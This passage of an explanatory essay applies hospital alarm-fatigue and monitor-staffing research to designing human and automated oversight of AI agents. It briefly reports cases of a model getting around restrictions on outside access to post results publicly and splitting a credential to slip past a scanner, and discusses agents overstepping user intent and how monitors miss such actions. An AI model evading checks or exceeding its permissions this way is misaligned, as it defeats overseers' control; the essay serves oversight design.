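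Medical researchers use the same idea to compare prediction models. In *Preparing for the bedside*, a study of a model that predicts postpartum depression, a model's net benefit at a threshold probability P is the number of true positives minus P/(1 − P) times the number of false positives, all divided by the number of patients. At a threshold of 1%, a false alarm counts 1/99 as much as a correct one. *A machine learning approach to predict intravenous immunoglobulin resistance in Kawasaki disease* explains that the threshold is lower when doctors or patients worry more about the disease, and higher when they worry more about the treatment.

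The rule has to hold for the lowest-risk cases that meet the threshold. In Birmingham, lowering the threshold from 6 to 5 added 126 reviews for each extra event detected. That is worthwhile only if staff would review a patient with a 0.8% chance of an event. The average of 52 reviews per event makes the change look more than twice as good as it was. Pankhurst and colleagues note that there is little evidence on how many lives the response to a score saves, so it is unknown whether 126 reviews is too many.

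B also depends on how good the reviewer is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and each was asked once to approve a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of them refused, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But if people at work were no better, a human review would avert less than a sixth as much harm as the automated check, and the threshold for asking a person would have to be more than six times as high for the same cost. A lower threshold can also reduce the value of every review, because frequent false alarms make people less reliable.

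### How the threshold rises when overseers are busy

An overseer with nothing else to do gives up little by reviewing one more case. But when there are more cases than overseers can handle, each review displaces another, and its downside is the harm the displaced review would have prevented.

The table continues the example with B at $5,000 and reviews that cost $10 and take five minutes, so each overseer can do 12 an hour. It shows how many cases one, two or four overseers would review if they always took the most valuable first.

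| Chance of a problem | Cases per hour | Harm averted per review | Four overseers | Two overseers | One overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | $500 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2% | 10 | $100 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.5% | 30 | $25 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 200 | $5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four overseers can review every case above the threshold of 0.2%. They should skip the 200 least likely cases even if they have time to spare, because a $10 review would avert only $5 of harm. With one overseer on duty, the effective threshold rises to 2%. Reviewing only the cases above 2% is the best use of one person's time, but it leaves $1,050 of expected harm per hour that more reviews could have averted. A second overseer would avert half of that for $120 in wages.

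A company can easily miss such a rise in the threshold. If software adjusts the threshold to keep the queue from growing too long, the queue looks the same with one overseer on duty as with four. Overseers may also raise the threshold by skimming or dismissing the cases that seem least urgent. Similarly, Pankhurst and colleagues report that when hospitals used paper charts, ward staff often did not pass on alerts, rightly or wrongly. Electronic records send alerts automatically, so a hospital that switches to them may discover how many alerts its staff had not been passing on.

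The company should therefore keep a written threshold and count the cases that exceed it but get no review. It should also limit how far the effective threshold may rise, and add overseers or run fewer instances when the threshold reaches that limit.

### Graded responses

NEWS2 matches the response to the score, and AI companies can do the same. Each step takes more resources than the one before it, so it should require a higher probability of a problem or greater possible harm.

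| Response | On a ward | For an AI instance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look again sooner | Hourly checks | An earlier review, or a monitor on every action | A few minutes |
| Second opinion | Assessment by the ward's doctor | A different monitor or another overseer reads the log | Some delay |
| Specialist | Critical care team | An engineer who knows the system at risk | Scarce expert time |
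| Halt | None, because a patient cannot be paused | Suspension of the instance and its access | Lost work |

Checking a flagged session again takes little effort and can greatly improve the evidence. In the example with one bad session in 10,000, suppose a second automated check is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors. Out of a million sessions, the first check flags 10,089. The second also flags 81 of the 90 bad sessions in that group and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. People then review about 180 sessions instead of about 10,000, and 45% of those they review are bad. However, sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%.

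Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check. A model first decides quickly whether to block each risky action, with instructions to block it if in doubt. If it chooses to block, the same model reasons about the action before making a final decision. On 10,000 actions from employees' work, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

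Whether the second stage is worth adding depends on the base rate. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the first stage alone would flag about 8,600 out of every 100,000 actions, and 1% of the flags would be correct. Both stages together would flag about 480, and 17% would be correct. If people had to review every flag, the second stage would save them about 780 reviews for each additional dangerous action it missed. That makes it worth adding at a threshold of one in 500. If the harm averted were ten times as great, the threshold would be one in 5,000 and the second stage would not be worth adding.

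The two stages' errors are also unlikely to be independent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. As with repeated human reviews, a second check is more useful if it uses a different model or different information.

### When to pause an instance automatically

A pause is most useful when a later review could not repair the damage. An overseer can restore a file after an instance edits it if the company keeps earlier versions, but a review helps only beforehand if the instance is about to wipe a disk that has no backup. Automatic pauses should therefore be mainly for irreversible actions. Claude Code works roughly this way. It edits files inside a project without any check, because users can undo the changes, and sends riskier actions to the automated check. Anthropic explains that after a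 block, the agent first looks for a safer way to continue. The software stops it and calls the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

The company has to judge reversibility by an action's consequences. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that got around restrictions on outside access and posted its results to a public site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

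Pausing only for irreversible actions could still miss a serious problem that builds up through a series of harmless-looking steps. In another case, the same model split an access credential into two pieces to get it past a scanner that had blocked its use. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole session for signs that the model is evading its limits. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI set the monitor conservatively at first and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less. Signs of evasion justify a pause even when the latest step is reversible, because the instance may also get around the next check.

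Jarmak warns that if an instance keeps working while its case waits for a decision, a refusal may come too late, but if everything stops, one doubtful case holds up unrelated work. The company should decide in advance whether a flag pauses one action, one instance or the whole fleet, and who can restart what was paused.

### An example of tiered oversight by AI agents

In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a system of AI agents to check the safety of medical requests and decisions. The agents play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist in up to three tiers. Each agent gives a risk level, a confidence score, its reasoning and a recommendation on whether to escalate. If any agent in a tier recommends escalation, the case goes to the next tier, which can accept it or send it back. Higher tiers accepted 85% of cases from the first tier and 70% of those from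 the second.

The system beat the other methods on four of five safety benchmarks, by up to 8.2 percentage points. It took about 19 seconds per case, compared with 4 for a single model, and cost about six times as much.

Removing the first-tier agents reduced safety the most, and putting the most capable models there worked nearly as well as using them in every tier. This makes sense because the higher tiers never see a case that the first tier wrongly clears. A company that saves money by using a very weak first monitor may therefore lose much of the benefit of the later checks. However, the evidence is limited because Kim and colleagues removed tiers on only one benchmark. They also describe its lower scores as safer but treat higher ones as better, presumably because they reversed the scale.

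The system requested human oversight more often when its agents were confident that the risk was high than when they were unsure. That fits the cost rule, which weighs harm as well as probability. It also means a company should not escalate on low confidence alone.

In a small test with six doctors and 20 triage cases, the system got 8 cases (40%) right alone and 12 (60%) with the doctors' feedback. The doctors alone averaged 52%. Feedback corrected four answers and made none worse, but with only four changes the improvement could be due to chance. The doctors agreed moderately on whether each case needed human oversight (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and hardly at all on whether the system's recommendations were appropriate (0.26).

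The agents are also general-purpose models playing medical roles. Kim and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model may share errors.

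## Alarm fatigue and how to reduce it

Anyone who bases a threshold on the value of a review assumes that the review will happen promptly. Hospital staff often respond late, and clinicians usually blame alarm fatigue, in which people who get many non-actionable alarms respond slowly to later ones or miss them. An alarm is actionable if it is correct and calls for action.

### Two video studies of nurses

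In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital, half of them in intensive care and half on a general ward. Up to six cameras in each room recorded the patient, the monitor and the door, and reviewers then judged about 5,000 alarms. Among alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward.

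When a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room, the researchers timed how long nurses took to enter or look in. They grouped these times by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Setting | Non-actionable alarms in two hours | Median response (minutes) | Time by which nurses had answered 90% (minutes) | Modelled response (minutes, 95% CI) |
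|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 2.8 (1.9–3.8) |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 5.3 (4.0–6.7) |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.5 (4.3–12.7) |
| Ward | 0–29 | 9.8 | 25.0 | 7.7 (6.3–9.1) |
| Ward | 30–79 | 11.6 | 44.6 | 11.5 (9.6–13.3) |
| Ward | 80 or more | 8.3 | 63.8 | 15.6 (11.0–20.1) |

In intensive care, the median response took ten times as long after 80 or more such alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median response time was lowest in the group with the most alarms, but the slowest responses became much slower, and one in ten responses took more than an hour. The modelled times rise steadily in both settings, but the model assumes that exposure lengthens all response times by the same factor, which does not fit the ward's figures well.

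The study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours may simply be having a busier shift.

Bonafide's team published a larger study in JAMA Pediatrics in 2017. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, it covered 551 hours of video of 100 children and 38 nurses. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, or one in 235. Each child set off an average of about 21 alarms an hour, so a nurse with three patients would have heard about one a minute.

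The median response took 10.4 minutes. Responses took about 15% longer with each hour of the shift, rising from 6.1 minutes in the second hour to 14.1 in the eighth. For alarms that signalled a lethal heart rhythm, the median was 1.2 minutes. This study did adjust for other factors, and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours then had no clear association with how fast nurses responded. The 2015 result may therefore be due more to busy shifts or particular patients than to the alarms themselves.

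### Tiredness or a reasonable guess

Nurses may respond slowly to alarms because they are tired, which makes them notice less and take longer over everything. They may also have learned that an alarm is almost certainly unimportant, so they sensibly finish what they are doing first. If checking an alarm takes a minute, a nurse who checked every alarm in the 2017 study would have spent almost four hours checking for each alarm that mattered.

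The two causes need different remedies. Breaks and shorter shifts help a tired nurse, but they do not change the odds that an alarm is real. A nurse who discounts alarms needs a larger share of them to be real, or more information about each one. In the 2015 study, the message on the nurse's phone gave only a room number and the word "monitor".

Several findings suggest that nurses discount alarms selectively. Nurses reached lethal-rhythm alarms in about a minute, whereas general tiredness should slow every response. In the 2017 study, they also responded about twice as fast to children who had already had an alarm that needed treatment (5.5 minutes versus 10.7).

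Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where the team works, reports that nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average. This may be partly circular as evidence that nurses can tell which alarms matter. By the 2015 study's definition, an alarm usually counted as actionable because staff had acted on it. If a child's oxygen level recovered before a slow nurse arrived, nobody would have acted, and the reviewers might have classed the alarm as non-actionable.

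Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, found that nurses in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns were similarly selective. They filmed ten infants for about 2,400 hours. When a critical alarm sounded and no nurse was in the room, a nurse came within 90 seconds 26% of the time. The figures for each infant imply rates of 38% and 48% for the two with sepsis and about 17% for the two with chronic lung disease. The infant with the fewest alarms (75 in five days) had the lowest rate, about 10%, so nurses were not simply ignoring the infants with the most alarms.

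In a survey at the same unit, only 23% of nurses said they respond to a critical alarm by going straight to the room. Nurses generally looked at their handheld device first and considered what they knew about the infant. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) likewise found that nurses rely on clinical context, and that they thought treatment was necessary in only 7% of the responses observed.

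The best evidence that tiredness plays a role is that nurses responded to alarms more slowly as their shifts went on. Bonafide's team treated hours worked as a measure of fatigue, but by the eighth hour a nurse may also have more unfinished work and will have learned which patients set off false alarms.

These data make it unlikely that tiredness is the whole explanation, but they don't show how much each cause contributes. To find out, researchers would have to change one thing at a time. They could give some nurses extra breaks without changing the alarms, and give others the same number of alarms but make a larger share of them actionable.

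Even if it is reasonable for nurses to discount alarms, patients can die as a result. A nurse who assumes that every alarm can wait is right 234 times out of 235, but may respond ten minutes late to the one urgent alarm.

### What reduces alarms on wards

Some alarms are wrong, or invalid, for example because a child moved and disturbed a sensor. On the ward in the 2015 study, 61% of alarms about a patient's condition were invalid. A filter that removed all of them would have raised the share of alarms that needed action only from 1.0% to 2.5%, because most of the remaining alarms were correct but needed no action.

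Wider limits can remove many alarms. One analysis found that raising the upper heart-rate limit from 120 to 130 beats a minute cut heart-rate alarms by more than half. Bonafide and colleagues' results suggest that a ward might lose little by this, since none of the 266 heart-rate alarms in their ward data was actionable. However, with a sample of that size, the true rate of actionable alarms could still be about 1%.

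Short delays work because many readings soon return to normal. In the Dutch unit, low-oxygen alarms already had a ten-second delay. When no nurse was in the room, half of them stopped within about ten seconds of sounding and three quarters within 22 seconds. Another ten seconds' delay would have removed about half of these alarms, but the rest would have sounded ten seconds later. That is a drawback for very premature babies, because researchers have linked periods of low oxygen lasting more than a minute to later disability and death.

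An alarm that stops without anyone silencing it may still have prompted useful care. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* classes 67% of a unit's lower-priority oxygen alarms as self-resolving, but notes that the monitor's records could not show whether a nurse had increased the infant's oxygen or changed the infant's position. A hospital that removed every alarm of this kind could therefore lose some useful ones.

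Hospitals can also stop monitoring patients who do not need it. Dressler and colleagues (2014) built national guidelines on heart monitoring into a Delaware health system's electronic orders. The number of patients on heart monitors outside intensive care fell by 70%, with no clear rise in deaths or emergency calls. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have hidden some harm.

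Most studies of alarm reduction are too small to show that reducing alarms is safe. Whalen and colleagues (2014) cut audible alarms on a Boston heart unit by 89% in a six-week pilot, mainly by changing alarm limits and settings, and reported no harm from missed events. But zero cases of harm in six weeks is compatible with a true rate of up to 26 a year.

### How people answer AI approval requests

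Evidence about nurses applies to people who oversee AI only if they also tire or learn to expect false alarms. AI developers have begun to publish direct evidence on this. Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval requests by one Anthropic count, and 97% according to an Anthropic article from August 2026.

A high approval rate does not in itself show carelessness. If 97% of the commands were acceptable, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything. But a user may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they noticed a danger.

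Planted dangerous commands are a better test. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused about 17% of them early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Either the longer time spent working or the long run of safe commands could explain this decline. Neither explains why the testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session. They may not have recognised the danger, or they may have formed a habit of approving commands in earlier work.

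Requests can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents and finds that users' review of actions played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave them too little information (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a short setup script may look routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Like the nurse's text message, such a request alerts the user that a decision is needed but includes little information on which to base it.

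*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of asking for permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of them went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

| Method | Average number of requests | Share of excessive actions approved when asked |
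|---|---|---|
| Participant decides on every action | 18 | 40% |
| A model decides which actions need approval | 10 | 46% |
| Participant sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

The model's 10 requests included all seven excessive actions, so most of the alarms in that group were correct. Under either explanation, fewer and better alarms should have made people more careful, but this group approved slightly more of the excessive actions than the group that saw every request. The 67% is harder to interpret because participants' own rules determined which actions they were asked about, and most had chosen to be asked each time.

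Participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions, which is probably too short to get tired or to learn how often requests are excessive, so the experiment is weak evidence about fatigue over a working day. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra actions, since most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Still, the experiment suggests that reducing the number of requests does not reliably make people careful.

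Experienced users also supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. This rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

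Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but the change may partly result from the settings, because users who turn off approvals can no longer refuse a bad action and can only interrupt it. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Users most often interrupted to give missing context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic did not measure how many interruptions prevented harm, or how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt.

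Developers have responded by asking users for approval less often. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, runs agents in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can act without asking. They need approval only to reach outside it. Cursor reports that these agents stop 40% less often than agents without a sandbox. This is similar to taking stable patients off monitors, but a sandbox also limits the harm an agent can do.

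*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a further step at OpenAI, where a second AI agent reviews actions that would leave the sandbox. Coding sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval. The reviewing agent approves about 99% of actions, so safety depends largely on whether the 1% it refuses includes the dangerous ones.

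### A model of reviewers who tire

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models how escalating more cases could make a system less safe. An automated monitor scores the risk of each of 125 actions by a coding agent. Actions that score above a threshold go to a human reviewer, and the others run without review.

The reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first C cases, where C is the reviewer's capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with each case until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 35th case and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

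Dangerous actions run without review if the monitor escalates too few actions, but escalating too many tires reviewers, who then miss some of the dangerous ones. The table shows the best balance for three levels of reviewer capacity.

| Capacity | Share of actions escalated at the optimum | Dangerous actions let through at the optimum | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
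| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan states that this result follows from the assumptions. The fatigue curve is assumed, the 125 cases were chosen to be hard, and the reviewers are simulated. Two thirds of the actions count as dangerous, which helps explain why the monitor should escalate so many. In the model, a fresh reviewer is also perfectly accurate, whereas most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even early in a session. The percentages are therefore not estimates for any real company.

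The result also depends on the order of the cases. On a rough calculation, if a reviewer with a capacity of 25 saw all the dangerous actions before any safe ones, escalating everything would let through only about 37% of the dangerous actions, compared with 42% at the optimum in the table. In this model, extra cases do harm only when they come before important ones, so a company can reduce the problem by sorting cases by risk. This requires cases that can wait, and approval requests often can't, because the agent has stopped until it gets an answer.

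The model includes tiredness but not discounting, so its reviewer tires at the same rate whether the alarms are mostly right or mostly wrong. A reviewer who discounts alarms might stay attentive through 60 cases if half of them were real, but stop looking closely after 10 false ones. Removing false alarms should help under either explanation, but tiredness also limits how many correct alarms one person can handle.

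### An alarm budget

If a company does not remove useless alarms, its users may remove them carelessly. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Anthropic considered many of these rules so broad that they allowed practically anything. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that people may repeatedly approve the same request out of fatigue, so permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

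An alarm budget limits how many alarms each overseer gets per shift. Once the company reaches the limit, anyone who wants to add an alarm has to remove another or pay for more overseers. The right limit depends on how long each alarm takes to check and how many instances one person can follow.

The company should record how many alarms each rule produces, what share of them are actionable, and how quickly overseers respond at different points in the shift. It cannot judge whether an alarm was actionable from the overseer's response alone, because a tired overseer may dismiss a real problem. A second person should check a random sample of dismissed alarms without knowing the first overseer's decision.

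If almost none of a rule's alarms are actionable, the company can raise the threshold, add a second automated check, or put the instance in a sandbox where the action can do no harm. For reversible actions, it can also wait to see whether the suspicious behaviour continues.

The fact that few of an alarm's alerts require action is not enough reason to remove it. In Bonafide and colleagues' 2015 study, all five alarms for critical heart rhythms were false, but no hospital should turn those alarms off. They are worth checking as long as they are infrequent enough that people keep responding.

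After removing an alarm, the company should keep the rule running in the background and record what it would have flagged. Suppose the rule would have produced 1,000 alarms a week, each taking five minutes to check. Checking all of them would take 83 hours, but checking a random sample of 50 would take about four. If the company found no real problems in six weeks of samples (300 alarms), the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or almost 10 missed problems a week. The company therefore needs a much larger sample before it removes an alarm for severe harm.

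The company can also plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests at random points in a shift, as Anthropic did once per session in its experiment. To test whether overseers miss problems because they are tired or because they have learned to discount alarms, it could then give some overseers extra breaks and others a higher share of planted problems. If breaks improve detection, the company should shorten shifts or rotate staff more often. If a higher share of planted problems improves it, the company should reduce false alarms, and might keep planting problems so that overseers continue to expect real ones.

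Neither remedy would help if overseers no longer understood the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who rely on automation for long periods lose the skills they need to judge it. They recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention and taking separate measures to preserve their expertise. If experienced overseers keep missing the same kinds of planted problem even when they are rested and most alarms are real, the company should suspect a lack of skill and give them regular practice doing the work themselves.

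## How many patients or AI instances one person can watch

Every extra patient or AI instance brings more alarms, so a limit on alarms per overseer also limits how many instances each overseer can watch. Hospitals have studied this limit most directly in cardiac telemetry, where patients wear transmitters that send heart traces to a central screen. According to a commentary published by AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, some hospitals employ monitor watchers, who watch a bank of screens and alert nurses but have no patients of their own. Some smaller hospitals give the job to intensive care nurses on top of their usual work.

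### Laboratory tests of monitor watchers

In *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (2015), Segall, Hobbs and colleagues randomly assigned 42 telemetry technicians and nurses to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients' heart traces for four hours. One simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. The other traces were recordings of real patients. Participants also kept records and reported events by phone, as they would at work.

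Participants who watched more patients took longer to report the cardiac arrest and were worse at recognizing less critical events. Those watching 48 patients missed the goal of reporting the arrest in under 20 seconds significantly more often than those at any other load.

The trial was too small to show that 40 is a safe number. Each group had only eight or nine people, and each person faced a single cardiac arrest. If four out of eight people missed the goal, the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 84%, so a large difference between watching 16 patients and watching 40 could easily have gone undetected.

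Watchers at work may also do worse than watchers in a laboratory, because they wait much longer for a real emergency. *Telemetry Monitor Watchers Reduce Bedside Nurses’ Exposure to Alarms* (Palchaudhuri, Chen and colleagues, 2017) covers two months of alerts at a Baltimore hospital where two watchers followed an average of 66 patients. None of the system's 6,954 alerts for suspected lethal heart rhythms led to a call for the resuscitation team.

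Even a load well below 48 can be too much for one person to notice some kinds of alert quickly. In *Virtual Monitoring Technician Performance in High-Fidelity Simulations of Remote Patient Monitoring* (Sanghavi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), 12 technicians each watched 36 heart traces for an hour. They noticed urgent alerts in 9 seconds and the two middle grades in 35 to 39 seconds, but took 13 minutes to notice advisory alerts, which appeared on the screen without a sound. Overall, they responded correctly 52% of the time. Their ability to tell real signals from noise corresponded to an AUC of about 0.63, under the usual assumptions for that conversion.

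The technicians' performance did not change significantly over the hour, so tiredness probably does not explain the missed alerts. They may have relied on sounds to direct their attention. If overseers of AI instances do the same, they could miss a warning shown only as a colour change on a dashboard for a long time, even when watching a moderate number of instances.

### Watching from the ward or from a distance

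A watcher who notices a problem still has to reach someone who can act. Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, simulated arrhythmias on six working wards in three hospitals. They ran 62 simulations to time the watchers and 128 to time the wards. Wards responded faster when the watchers sat on the ward than when they worked elsewhere. Nurses who felt busier took longer to respond, and experience made no difference.

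Responses were also faster when an intermediary passed the message from the watcher to the nurse, which is surprising because it adds a step. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Simulations for Comparing Remote Telemetry Monitoring Systems* (2018) had compared two hospitals and found the opposite, with faster responses at the one where watchers and nurses had more direct contact. An intermediary might help by finding a free nurse when the patient's own nurse is busy. But neither study could separate the effect of the communication method from the many other differences between hospitals.

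For AI, physical distance matters less than whether the overseer can stop an instance without asking anyone. If only an engineer on another team can cut off the instance's access, the response time includes the time it takes to reach that engineer.

The benefit of having a dedicated watcher is uncertain. Relias Media's *Are Dedicated Monitor Watchers Necessary?* describes a study that compared two nine-month periods on a 26-bed heart unit, one with a nurse watching the monitors (1,185 patients) and one without (1,198 patients). Deaths did not differ significantly, but a single unit probably had too few deaths to reveal a modest benefit.

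### Cleveland Clinic's off-site unit

In March 2014, Cleveland Clinic began monitoring patients at four hospitals from a separate site. One technician there watched up to 48 patients, according to Medical Xpress' *Study examines use of off-site monitoring of cardiac telemetry and clinical outcomes* (2016). A load of 48 patients had the worst results in the laboratory trial. The Clinic also required doctors to choose a reason for monitoring from a standard list, to reduce the number of low-risk patients on telemetry.

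Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* reports that the hospital's central monitoring unit monitored 99,048 patients in its first 13 months and sent nurses 410,534 notifications, or roughly 43 an hour. Emergency teams were called to 3,243 patients. For 979 of them, heart rate or rhythm had changed in the hour before the call, and technicians had correctly notified staff in 772 of these cases (79%).

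The 772 cases are only 24% of the emergencies, because most emergencies had no such change beforehand. Better technicians could not have raised that share. Similarly, overseers who see only an AI instance's commands will miss any failure that the commands don't reveal, however few instances they watch.

The number of patients monitored each week fell by 15.5% compared with the previous 13 months, and cardiac arrests went from 126 to 122. This suggests that the hospitals could stop monitoring some patients without a large increase in arrests. There was no randomised control group, and the difference of four arrests could easily be chance, so these results do not show that the off-site unit prevented any arrests. The unit and the standard list also started together, so their effects are hard to separate.

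The Clinic also reports that technicians warned an emergency team before 27 patients' hearts stopped, and that 25 of these patients were resuscitated. It compares this with a national survival rate of about 24%. The comparison is too favourable because these patients had a team on the way before the arrest, and some people who are resuscitated die later in their stay.

The Clinic's later data show why the number of patients is a poor measure of a technician's load. Cantillon, Burkle and colleagues (2019), in *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring*, analysed 72,199 monitoring orders at the main hospital. Emergency calls followed 1.3% of the orders for patients recovering from heart surgery, but 6.9% of those for patients with blood clots in the deep veins or lungs. A technician watching 48 patients of the second kind would have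 about five times as many emergencies. (Doctors had to renew each order after 72 hours, so a patient with a long stay could count more than once. The same may be true of the 99,048.)

Cleveland Clinic's *Advanced Technology and Innovative Staffing Push the Envelope in Cardiac Monitoring* describes an algorithm that picks out the few patients, among more than a thousand, who need a closer look. With such a filter, the number of patients one technician can watch depends mostly on how many the algorithm selects. The same applies to a person overseeing AI instances who sees only what an automated monitor flags.

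### Why waits grow sharply with load

Suppose alarms arrive at random times to one overseer, who handles them in order of arrival. Let u be the share of the overseer's time spent on alarms, and let w be the average wait before the overseer starts on an alarm, measured in average handling times. On average, an alarm spends w + 1 handling times waiting and being handled, so a new alarm finds u(w + 1) others ahead of it. In the simplest model, each of those takes one more handling time on average, so w = u(w + 1), which gives w = u/(1 − u).

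The table applies this to alarms that take two minutes each to handle. The last column comes from the same model, in which the share of alarms that wait longer than t is u × e^(−(1 − u)t/S), where S is the handling time.

| Share of time busy | Average wait in handling times | Average wait | Alarms waiting over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 min | 4% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 4.7 min | 16% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 min | 29% |
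| 90% | 9 | 18 min | 55% |
| 95% | 19 | 38 min | 74% |

An overseer who goes from 80% to 90% busy handles only an eighth more alarms, but the average wait more than doubles. Idle time keeps the waits short, so a manager who assigns more instances to an overseer who is idle for a fifth of the day will make alarms wait longer. The model assumes that handling times vary widely. If every alarm took the same time to handle, the average waits would be half as long but would rise just as steeply.

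Alarms are harder to handle when they arrive in bursts. If 20 two-minute alarms arrive together, they add 40 minutes of work. An overseer who is normally busy 80% of the time has 12 spare minutes an hour, so clearing the backlog takes three hours and 20 minutes. It would take 80 minutes for an overseer who is normally busy 50% of the time, and almost seven hours for one who is busy 90% of the time. A fleet of AI instances is prone to bursts because one faulty update can set off alarms in many instances at once. Handling the most dangerous cases first shortens their wait but doesn't reduce the total work.

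Real handling times also change with load. *Doctors Under Load* (Batt and Terwiesch, 2012) reports that crowding in a hospital emergency department slowed common tasks such as collecting laboratory samples, while staff changed how they treated patients to speed things up. Overseers who skim cases when they are busy would likewise keep the queue shorter than the formula predicts.

Overseers can reduce waits by sharing a queue of alarms. If two people, each busy 80% of the time, share one queue instead of working from separate queues, the average wait falls from 4 times the average handling time to 1.8 times. With ten people, it falls to 0.2 times. The gain is smaller if alarms take longer to handle because the person who answers doesn't know the instance's task.

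### Agents that stop and wait

Cruise, a driverless taxi service that has since closed, said in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time and that it had about one remote worker for every 15 to 20 cars. Those figures imply that each worker spent roughly 30% to 80% of their time helping cars. At 80%, if each worker had a separate queue, cars would have waited on average four times as long as it took to help one car, so a shared queue would have been important.

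Like a stuck car, a coding agent that stops for approval makes no new requests while it waits, so the queue cannot grow without limit. Robotics researchers use "fan-out" to mean the number of machines one person can keep working. If an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of a person's attention, the simplest estimate is (20 + 5)/5, or five agents. But that assumes no two agents need help at the same time. The table shows what happens if the times vary at random around those averages.

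| Agents per person | Agents working at any moment | Average wait for the person | Share of time the person is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 2 min | 55% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 6 min | 80% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 25 min | 99% |

Increasing the number of agents from five to ten adds less than one working agent on average, and agents wait about four times as long. The model leaves out the time a person needs to recall what each agent was doing, which probably increases with the number of agents.

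If agents stop and wait when they raise an alarm, overloading the overseer mainly delays their work, at least until users lose patience and approve requests too quickly or turn them off. Agents that keep running while an alarm waits can go on doing harm, so an organisation should assign fewer of them to each overseer, unless their alarms are much rarer or quicker to handle.

### Calculating a ratio

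No ratio from a hospital or a taxi company can be applied directly to a fleet of AI instances. Telemetry patients in Baltimore each set off about five alerts a day, while each child in Bonafide's 2017 video study set off about 21 alarms an hour, roughly 100 times as many. The two studies counted alarms differently, but the gap is so large that watching the same number of patients would be a very different workload in each place.

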